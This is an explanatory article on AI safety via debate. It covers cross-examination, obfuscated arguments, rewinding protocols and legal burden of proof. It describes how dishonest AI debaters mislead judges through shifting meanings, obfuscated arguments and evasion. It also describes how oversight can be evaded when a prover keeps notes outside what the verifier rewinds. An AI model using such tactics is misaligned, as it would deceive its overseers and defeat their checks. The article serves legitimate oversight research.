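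The team also changed the scoring to stop debaters from exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the opponent says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the exaggerating debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one stated probability over the other. Measured in natural logarithms, the exaggerating debater gains 0.02 points if the claim is true but loses 5.3 if it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

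Separate probabilities can also mislead when claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest argument depends on both A and B, and the honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let the honest debater assume the opponent is right about A when giving a probability for B. The honest debater can then give A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 0% if A is true, so the chance that both are true is zero.

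### Claims that change their meaning

Forcing a debater to defend one specific claim doesn't help much if the claim can mean several things. An unfamiliar concept is hard to describe precisely in 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters chose whatever meaning suited them once they knew which part of their argument was under attack.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove Y and argues as follows:

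1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

X could mean X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or X2, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater claims to have meant X1 if the honest debater challenges step 1, and X2 if the honest debater challenges step 2. Either defence works on its own, but no single meaning makes both steps correct. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged.

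The iceberg debates contain a real example. An iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument relies on the ambiguity of "the displacement of the iceberg increases". If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the claim is true, because more of the ice is now below the waterline, but the water doesn't spill, because the air below the waterline no longer takes up any room. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase, because the iceberg weighs almost exactly what it did before.

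Structured rounds make it easier for a debater to exploit ambiguity. Each new round deals with only one part of the argument, so the judge may see a good defence of step 1 or step 2 without noticing that the two steps rely on different meanings of the same term. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters also have to use short, imperfect descriptions.

The honest debater could ask for a clarification or point out the change of meaning to the judge. If a term has only two meanings, one question is enough. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable meanings in these debates. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and even "weight" was open to interpretation. If the debaters run out of space before they have excluded all but one meaning, the dishonest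 debater can still choose among those that remain. Explaining this problem to the judge worked only sometimes.

### Putting questions to a saved copy

Cross-examination means putting questions to a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate went on. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. The debate continues, and the opponent challenges part of the argument.
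3. The opponent writes a question of up to 200 characters about the earlier statement.
4. The saved copy answers in up to 200 characters. It knows the debate only up to the statement and can't tell which part later came under attack.
5. The opponent may show the question and answer to the judge as part of an argument.

The opponent can ask fresh copies the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show. The judge spends no time on questions that neither side quotes.

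In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the volume of ice. There are three cases:

- **The copy usually says that it means only the ice.** The honest debater challenges the step from displacement to spilling. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the argument establishes an increase only for the ice.
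- **The copy usually says that it means the ice and the air.** The honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, since the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- **The copy refuses to answer or rejects both options.** The honest debater rephrases the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If the copy still avoids answering, the honest debater shows the exchange to the judge as evidence of evasion.

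A smaller example from the same rules concerns prime numbers. The honest debater says that there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says that there are five, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the count of two is correct, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the count of two is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in the range. In the example, a saved copy says that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater knows to challenge the count of two.

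Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could wait for a challenge and then choose a meaning in one sentence. Cross-examination makes it choose before it knows where the challenge will come. If the copies always give the same answer, the flaw stays in one place and the honest debater can attack it. If they don't, repeated questions will soon reveal the inconsistency. Suppose each copy independently says "only the ice" with a 60% chance and "the ice and the air" otherwise. More than 99% of the time, ten copies will give each answer at least once.

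Inconsistencies are also easy for a weak judge to recognise. A judge who does not understand displacement can still see that two answers to the same question conflict. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so clear evidence that a debater lied should decide the debate. This makes a false claim hard to defend, because the dishonest debater needs a consistent account from the beginning and can lose the whole reward over one contradiction.

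### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also increases what debate can achieve in theory. In the 2018 model, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that, with cross-examination, such a judge can settle any question in NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proof of "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

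This is because debaters can now refer to something far too long to write down. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computation with 2^n steps. The dishonest debater describes the computer's memory at the beginning, middle and end. If the memory is short enough to write out in full, the honest debater can keep challenging the faulty half, as in the prime-counting debate. After n rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check.

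If the memory is too large to write out, the dishonest debater can only describe it, and many possible contents will fit the description. Some may follow correctly from the beginning and others may lead correctly to the end, but none does both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can then choose contents that make that half look right. This is the iceberg trick with exponentially many possible contents, so no reasonable number of clarifying questions will rule out every bad interpretation.

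With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, for any bit of the computation's memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The honest debater can repeatedly split the computation in half and keep a half that contains an error, until one step remains. That step involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater states those bits as the saved copies would, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit, the honest debater asks the saved copies for it and shows the judge the contradiction.

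This argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. The honest debater must also know how the opponent's copies will answer, or at least how likely each answer is. Barnes and colleagues justify this by noting that both debaters are copies of one model, so each should know what the other knows. A commenter objected that a debater might reasonably spend all its effort on its own case and learn little about the opponent's. If someone races a copy of themselves and each solves a different puzzle, they don't know what the copy has discovered. The reply was that the debaters could share the model's internal calculations as well as its trained parameters, though it was uncertain how this would work out.

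The extra reach disappears when the debaters have realistic computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class resembles NP, except that the computer checking the proof may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands. They can't do this for an argument of exponential length, even if the judge would need to look at only a few lines of it.

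Cross-examination can still save the judge work. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation, and honest debaters need only polynomial time. But the method covers only computations that a person could in principle verify by reading the full record. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for this division of work, in which one debater computes and the other checks one step. It also proves that for any question debate can settle, the judge needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

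Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use separate copies to make random choices that neither debater can control. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, a step may depend on how likely a person is to find a flaw in a particular study. To choose an outcome with the right probability, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. The result is evenly distributed as long as at least one copy picked its number at random. If Bob thinks Alice stated the wrong probability, he stops the debate and the judge asks human raters about the study.

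### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team designed two substitutes. One is backtracking. If a debater gives an answer the opponent didn't expect, the debate returns to the statement in question. The debater confirms what the statement meant, and the opponent may then make different choices. If a debate ends without a surprise, both debaters could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has much the same effect as committing to those answers in advance. Backtracking depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep returning to earlier rounds to prevent the debate from finishing.

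The other substitute uses teams of two. Suppose Ann and her partner Amir debate against Ben and his partner Bea. Amir and Bea leave the room while Ann and Ben debate. Ben can write notes explaining what he means, which Ann can read but the judge can't. If Ann suspects that Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, she can call a challenge:

1. Bea reads the debate and the notes up to that statement, then answers Ann's question.
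2. Amir reads the whole debate and sees Ben's answer and Bea's answer, without their names.
3. Amir guesses which answer is Bea's. If he is right, Ann's team wins immediately.

If Ben's notes were clear and he kept to them, his answer should look like Bea's, and Amir can only guess. If Ben changed his answer to escape an attack, it should differ from Bea's in a way that Amir can predict.

A commenter pointed out that even a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 30% chance of winning the debate could call a challenge, guess, and raise its chance to 50%, even if a wrong guess meant defeat. A dishonest team should therefore call a challenge as soon as it thinks it will probably lose. The commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success.

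The challenge also leaks information. Calling one lets Amir read the whole debate so far, which Ann may want so that he can help her. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might call it early to stop the honest team from using it later.

Another commenter suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions and giving Ann the win if Ben and Bea answered differently. This removes the guess, but Ann could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners would disagree. Ben and Bea could also agree to always say yes. Asking one of them the opposite question might prevent this, as long as neither could tell which version they had received.

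Yes-or-no questions may also miss some deception. For example, a player in a guessing game might claim to have a word in mind but keep switching to another that fits all the answers so far. Asking the player's partner for the word would expose the trick, but if asked only whether the player has a word, the partner would know to say yes.

Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team version when they first described it. The later rules by Barnes and Christiano drop the guessing and have the partner answer the question. A debater whose partner may have to answer has a good reason to write clear notes.

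### Vague answers and unknown flaws

Cross-examination works best when an answer commits the debater to something. A saved copy of the opponent might instead say that a claim is "framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. The honest debater can quote this answer if the opponent later relies on the claim, and the opponent needs some specific claims to make an argument. But the judge has to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, as it sometimes is. An honest biologist asked whether viruses are alive might also say that the question rests on a poor definition. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat their rules.

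*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters could also inspect earlier copies of each other with transparency tools, which help work out what a model is computing. A debater might then find evidence of deception that the copy's answers don't reveal, but only if the tools are good enough to detect it.

Questioning can't reveal a flaw that the questioned debater doesn't know about. If the dishonest debater has built an obfuscated argument, its saved copies can answer every question consistently, and neither side will learn which step is wrong.

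The right to choose among several answers may also hurt the honest debater. Suppose an honest copy has a 5% chance of wording an answer carelessly. If the dishonest debater asks the question ten times, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer to show the judge. Showing all ten answers would put the careless one in context but take more of the judge's time.

Training could be unstable too. A debater benefits if copies of itself agree with each other but the opponent can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they can't communicate secretly. Any reasoning that leads one teammate to choose rock will also occur to the opponents, who will choose paper. The researchers thought the corresponding debate game has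 no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

Few published experiments have tested whether cross-examination works for language models. It should be easy to set up because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, developers can run the same model again without the later messages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024), for example, compares debate with a setup in which a judge questions a single AI, not with one in which debaters question saved copies. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but these involved people, and they didn't report win rates.

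It is also unclear how to combine cross-examination with newer protocols. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that all existing debate protocols are insufficient in some way. One of its open problems is whether researchers could add counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without losing its protection against obfuscated arguments.

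### Rewinding a single AI

Saved copies can also be useful without a second debater. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a weak verifier, acting as the judge, questions a single powerful AI, the prover. The verifier can return the prover to an earlier state and ask it something else. As in cross-examination, the prover's answer can't depend on questions that came after that state. This protocol works even if the only AI is dishonest, whereas debate needs one honest debater to look for the flaw.

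The prover's task is to carry out a long computation that consults an oracle many times. An oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a person's judgement. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover states the result and fixes a record of the computation, including all the oracle's answers. It does not send this record to the verifier.
2. The verifier asks for one entry in the record, returns the prover to the moment when it fixed the record, and asks for another.
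3. The verifier uses these entries to check that the computation follows from the claimed oracle answers. A special encoding spreads each error over many entries, so a few are enough.
4. The verifier picks some of the claimed oracle answers at random and compares them with the oracle's real answers.

The last step works only for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A prover that claims a false result must have falsified more than this fraction of the answers. If the fraction is 31%, a random check misses the false answers less than 69% of the time. The chance that 77 checks all miss them is below one in two trillion.

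Guan and colleagues measured how many oracle queries a verifier needs to check a computation that uses a classifier like the judge in the 2018 MNIST experiment. The classifier voted many times on whether one image showed a particular digit, each time seeing a random set of six pixels from that image, and the majority decided the result. The number of votes ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the verifier needed a median of only about 76 queries. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

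With 67 million votes, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but below about seven million votes it was slower. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation, or 0.9 seconds at the largest size. These times may understate the protocol's practical benefit, because the program looked up stored classifier answers almost instantly. If each answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would save much more by asking for 76 answers instead of millions.

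The experiment is still far from judging an AI's arguments. Without a prover, a verifier could have estimated these majority votes by sampling about 76 sets of pixels. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the vote was robust, and their estimates of the resources needed leave out saving and restoring the prover. Many arguments are not robust. In the pull request example, the defence of the code depended on one version number, and a few random checks would probably miss an error in that number.

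Rewinding a prover is like questioning several suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues prove that any proof system that relies on several provers who can't communicate works just as reliably with one prover that the verifier can rewind. But the guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. Cross-examination has the same weakness, because an AI debater that can write to a shared file could record which of its claims were attacked, and a saved copy could read that record and choose its answers accordingly.

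## Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that people defending wrong answers could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. None of the debate rules they tried, including cross-examination, prevented this.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument by four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
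- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that a debater who searches it in any simple way will probably miss those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Someone can be sure an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Bookkeepers are often in this position. If the bank confirms that an account holds $5,000 and a ledger of 1,000 entries ends at $6,000, the ledger contains an error, but the bank's figure doesn't show which entry to correct. Likewise, an honest debater with a good argument for the right answer may conclude from it that the opponent's argument must fail somewhere.

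This kind of argument works only if the dishonest debater doesn't know which step is false. Both debaters are copies of one model, so if the dishonest debater knew, the honest one would probably know too and could attack that step.

### Building one out of coin flips

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe:

1. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend.
2. It picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
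3. It makes sure that the subclaim would support the answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer.
5. It defends each of these two claims in the same way, and so on.

Let F be the false answer and A a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims both A and A ⇒ F, which means "if A is true, then F is true". In formal logic, such a statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

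The dishonest debater then picks two more statements, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true. It supports A with the claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It supports A ⇒ F with the claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Again, exactly one of the four is false:

| A | The other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
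| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1% chance. An honest debater who guesses which claim to pursue in each round will reach the false one about once in 1,000 debates. In the others, the judge will correctly find that the last claim is true.

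In pure logic, A could be the statement that some uncomputed digit of pi is even. But no judge would accept that a digit's parity has anything to do with an iceberg, so each subclaim in a real debate has to sound relevant. This requirement makes the recipe harder to follow, but it also helps the dishonest debater. Every false subclaim that the judge lets it assume is a substantial claim about the topic, and a debater that is allowed to assume enough false claims can easily defend another.

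### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test for prime numbers, which shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, and supports the test with a two-step proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

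The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and factoring such numbers is believed to be very hard.

Splitting the whole range at X doesn't quite work, though, because the honest debater would always know which part to attack. One of RSA-2048's two prime factors is below its square root and the other is above it, so the lower range contains a prime factor if X is at or above the square root, and the upper range contains one if X is below it. The dishonest debater can avoid this by splitting only the range below the square root, which contains only the smaller prime. The honest debater would then need to make about 1,000 correct choices to find it.

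So the honest debater can only reply that one of the claims is wrong, without saying which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the debaters keep splitting both arguments into smaller steps, any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in an actual debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. A capable opponent would therefore have found a mistake in the proof if there were one, while even a very capable honest debater might fail to find a factor.

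A commenter asked why the judge couldn't just verify every step of the honest argument. In this case, the judge probably could. One simple test is to raise 2 to the power N − 1 and divide the result by N. If N is an odd prime, the remainder is always 1, so any other remainder shows that N is not prime. The proof takes less than a page, and a computer can do the calculation for a 617-digit number in well under a second.

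Flaws in longer proofs can be harder to find. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. The theorem turned out to be true, so knowing the right answer would not have given a mathematician any reason to suspect the proof.

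### A reply that works just as well against the truth

The honest debater's only reply to an obfuscated argument is "There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't say where." A dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument that is sound. The reply takes one sentence, but the honest debater would have to defend every step to disprove it. Cross-examination has no specific claim to test because the reply doesn't single out any step.

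In both cases, the judge sees nearly the same debate about a long argument that a few errors would ruin. One debater says errors are unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says they are too likely.

Checking a few steps tells the judge little about whether a long argument is sound. Suppose the judge thinks that an argument of 1,000 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. If there is a flaw, 20 checks would miss it 98% of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.5%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check about 889 of the 1,000 steps without finding a flaw.

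Tiny doubts about each step also add up. If the steps are independent and the judge thinks each has a 99.93% chance of being correct, there is only about a 50% chance that all 1,000 are correct. The dishonest debater therefore doesn't need to make any single step look suspicious.

Suppose a debater replies that an argument has a flaw but can't locate it. A judge who always accepts this reply will reject long sound arguments, which breaks completeness, while one who always dismisses it will accept obfuscated arguments and break soundness. No fixed rule for handling the reply can avoid both problems, because neither the judge nor the debaters can see whether the flaw exists.

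Random checks work better if an argument can survive a few errors. Suppose that at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong before the conclusion fails. If the conclusion has failed, 20 random checks miss every error only about 12% of the time, so 20 clean checks raise the judge's confidence from 50% to about 89%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may only be able to trust arguments that random searching can test, which are either short or stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

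### What the physics arguments looked like

The researchers had known for years that perfect play in a debate could require an impractical amount of computing. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that people could create the problem in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

The published examples are about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree. The main question is at the top, with an honest answer and a dishonest one. Below it are subquestions, whose dishonest answers are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to show that "It speeds up" is the right answer. An argument is flawed if the dishonest answers at some point in the tree don't imply the one above them, or if a dishonest answer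 is obviously worse than the honest one.

Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every question in the tree. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half contained the mistake.

The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 questions in each tree with less than half of the tree written out. An honest argument for a problem about three icebergs had more than 20 questions, and only one of its branches had reached a point where the judge could decide.

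The debaters barely disagreed at the ends of the honest trees, where the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable.

The scoring rule explains why the judge must be so confident. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 99.9% likely and the dishonest debater says 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring described earlier, the honest debater gains about 0.04 points if the claim is true and loses about 3.7 if it is false. The honest debater therefore gains on average only if the judge thinks the claim is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. A layperson who has just learned what buoyancy means can rarely be that sure of a claim about icebergs.

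The dishonest debater can state a modest doubt at every step without ever looking unreasonable. If an argument had 30 independent steps and each really had a 96% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be only 29%.

Honest arguments can also contain weak steps. In the problem with three icebergs, the honest debater expected to lose if the judge had to decide one particular question, because it was unclear which Wikipedia quotations would support the answer. The debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around gravity and the buoyancy of the ice in both water and air. The judge may therefore find an apparent flaw in a correct argument more easily than the real flaw in an obfuscated one.

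These examples show that the researchers could build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would defeat other experts. A commenter noticed that in the problem about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

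The same tactic also appeared in debates without structured rounds, but it was less clear how much it helped there, because a dishonest debater could just as well dodge questions or deliberately misinterpret the opponent. Structured rounds removed those easier tricks but not obfuscation.

### From NEXP down to MA

The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes that the honest debater can always tell which half of an argument contains an error. A debater with limited computing power may have to guess. If an argument has 2^n steps and one is wrong, a debater who guesses has a 1 in 2^n chance of choosing the correct half at all n splits. With 50 splits, that chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

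This is why Barnes and Christiano's limit for polynomial-time debaters is MA rather than NEXP. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but is not trusted, sends Arthur a single proof whose length is polynomial in the size of the question. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and can use random numbers.

A yes-or-no question is in MA if Arthur's check meets two conditions. When the true answer is "yes", there is a proof that he accepts with a probability of at least two thirds. When it is "no", he accepts each proof with a probability of at most one third. He can repeat the check to make mistakes as rare as he likes.

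The argument in a debate takes the place of Merlin's proof. If the debaters can examine all of it, their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none. But an argument of exponential length can contain a flaw that no debater has time to find.

A commenter suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, then letting each quote passages from the other's argument and demand support for them. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But this method takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it only covers questions in MA. The original hope was that a short debate could settle a dispute about an argument too long for anyone to write.

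Even a polynomial length may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a computation that an AI can judge in a short form but people can judge only in a longer one. If the longer form has n^100 steps, it has 10^100 steps when n = 10. A recursive debate might use the short form as a guide and explore only one path through the long one. But the debaters would need to know which path leads to the error, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

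Human experts face a similar limit. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson with the same confidence. For example, a mechanic who has heard hundreds of worn bearings may recognise one by its sound. An explicit argument for the diagnosis couldn't rely on that experience, and might be so long and unfamiliar that the mechanic couldn't spot a mistake in it.

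### Can a judge tell the two kinds of argument apart?

One idea for detecting obfuscated arguments is to compare an argument with the debater's real reasons for its belief. An obfuscated argument is made up, so it isn't why anyone came to believe the answer. But an honest debater's argument may also have to differ from its own thinking. If it relied on a shortcut or an intuition, it has to justify that to the judge or find a longer argument that works without it.

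Length is no better as a warning sign. A judge who distrusted every long argument that depends on every step would avoid being misled by obfuscated arguments, but would also reject many of the honest arguments in the physics debates.

The RSA example suggests that if the opponent should have been able to find any flaw in an argument, their failure to name one is strong evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore consider obfuscation a problem only if the honest debater also can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. This may be because the claim is false, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because they know it from having seen many similar cases but can't explain this to the judge.

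A commenter proposed that when the dishonest debater presents a suspicious argument, the honest one could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply called this "the obvious next step" but warned that the honest debater might have only a sense, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean. A judge without that experience can't check it. The dishonest debater could also easily rebut a sound argument by claiming to have the same feeling about it.

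Barnes and Christiano suggest that with enough computing power, both debaters could instead write out their complete proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step. This would solve the problem for arguments of manageable length, but it would make the complicated rules of debate unnecessary.

They see two other ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without making it justify each conclusion step by step. Imitative generalisation, also called "learning the prior", takes the second approach. It tries to put what a model has learned into a form that people can use to make their own judgements. It is meant for knowledge like the mechanic's, which comes from patterns in experience and which debate probably can't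 supervise well.

### How serious the problem is in practice

Barnes and Christiano wrote that obfuscated arguments had caused serious problems in their experiments with people and might be a significant obstacle for AI debaters too. Some readers were less sure. One was surprised that an expert could so easily hide a flaw from an equally good expert, and wondered whether physics was unusual. Another thought that techniques for making models robust to misleading inputs might solve the problem, but did not say which techniques.

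What people do may also be a poor guide to what AI systems will do. The reply to the question about outside experts added that models might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it. A language model can write thousands of plausible subclaims that a person would have to invent one by one.

Another commenter doubted that most bad arguments work this way. In the commenter's view, people disagree most when they hold different worldviews, and the wrong beliefs in each worldview support one another. When someone points out a contradiction, the other person explains it away with another belief. If this is right, obfuscation may be rare in everyday disputes, but debate would still have a problem, because a debater with such a worldview always has a plausible reply.

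Irving has written that studies of scalable oversight since the original paper have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that deliberately probe it. An experiment that uses short arguments may make debate look reliable only because the debaters can find every flaw.

Giving up debate wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. In iterated amplification, another proposal for scalable oversight, an AI answers hard questions by breaking them into easier ones, and developers then train a new model on the answers. According to a comment from Barnes and Christiano's side of the discussion on their post, a question might break down into subquestions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree of questions can give a wrong answer, and developers can't always tell it from a good tree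 that gives a right answer without going through the whole tree.

Views differ on how much depends on solving this problem, as part of a wider disagreement about AI alignment. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably could not achieve superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

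Solving obfuscated arguments would not by itself settle that dispute. Buhl and colleagues list a solution as one of four things that would together solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding an AI for the behaviour people want. The others are debate itself, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

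## Burden of proof and the default verdict

A judge must give a verdict even when nobody can confirm or refute a long argument, because training needs a reward. Similarly, a court must decide a case even when the evidence is thin or contradictory, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. It does this by applying the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a point is left unsettled.

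### Producing evidence and persuading the court

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) uses a murder trial to explain the two duties that make up the burden of proof. The first, the burden of production, is the duty to offer enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody answers it. The prosecution must produce evidence that the defendant killed someone and did so intentionally. A defendant who claims self-defence must also produce some evidence of it, or the claim fails.

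The burden of persuasion is the duty to make an argument that prevails over the arguments against it. In the criminal law that Calegari and Sartor describe, a defendant who claims self-defence must first produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence.

Each party usually has to prove its own claims. Some exceptions protect weaker parties such as consumers, and courts can consider how hard it is to prove that something did not happen. The details vary by country and area of law.

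The standard of proof is how convincing an argument must be. Private law often requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the comments on *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, the post's author says the criminal standard is in some sense contrary to truth-seeking, because it reflects a preference for punishing too little over too much.

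Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that p is the probability of guilt. The expected harm is 10(1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so the court should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

### A doctor who can't show that she followed the guidelines

Calegari and Sartor describe the burden of persuasion as a procedure with two stages. The first stage ignores the burden and gives every argument one of three labels:

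- **Accepted**, if every argument that attacks it has the label "rejected".
- **Rejected**, if at least one accepted argument attacks it.
- **Undecided**, in all other cases.

If several ways of labelling the arguments fit these rules, the procedure uses the one that accepts the fewest.

In one of their examples, a patient suffers harm during treatment. The doctor is liable unless she was not negligent, and she was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines. Some evidence suggests she followed them, and equally strong evidence suggests she didn't.

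Nobody disputes the harm, so the judge accepts it in the first stage. The two arguments about the guidelines attack each other and neither is stronger, so both are undecided. Whether the doctor was negligent depends on the guidelines, and whether she is liable depends on her negligence. These questions are therefore undecided too, and a judge who stopped here would have no verdict.

The second stage changes only the undecided labels. Suppose that the doctor has the burden of persuasion on negligence, as Calegari and Sartor say she does in Italian law. The procedure then works as follows:

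1. The argument that the doctor was not negligent fails to prevail over its rival, so the procedure rejects it.
2. The procedure accepts the rival argument, that she was negligent.
3. Her defence against liability relied on her not being negligent, so the procedure rejects the defence.
4. Nothing now stands against the argument from harm to liability, and the patient wins.

If the patient had to prove negligence instead, the same rules and evidence would produce the opposite verdict. The procedure would reject the argument that the doctor was negligent, her defence would succeed, and she would win.

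The patient can also have the burden of proof on liability as a whole while the doctor has it on negligence, which lawyers call an inversion of the burden. The procedure deals with negligence first, so the doctor's failure to prove her diligence helps the patient prove liability.

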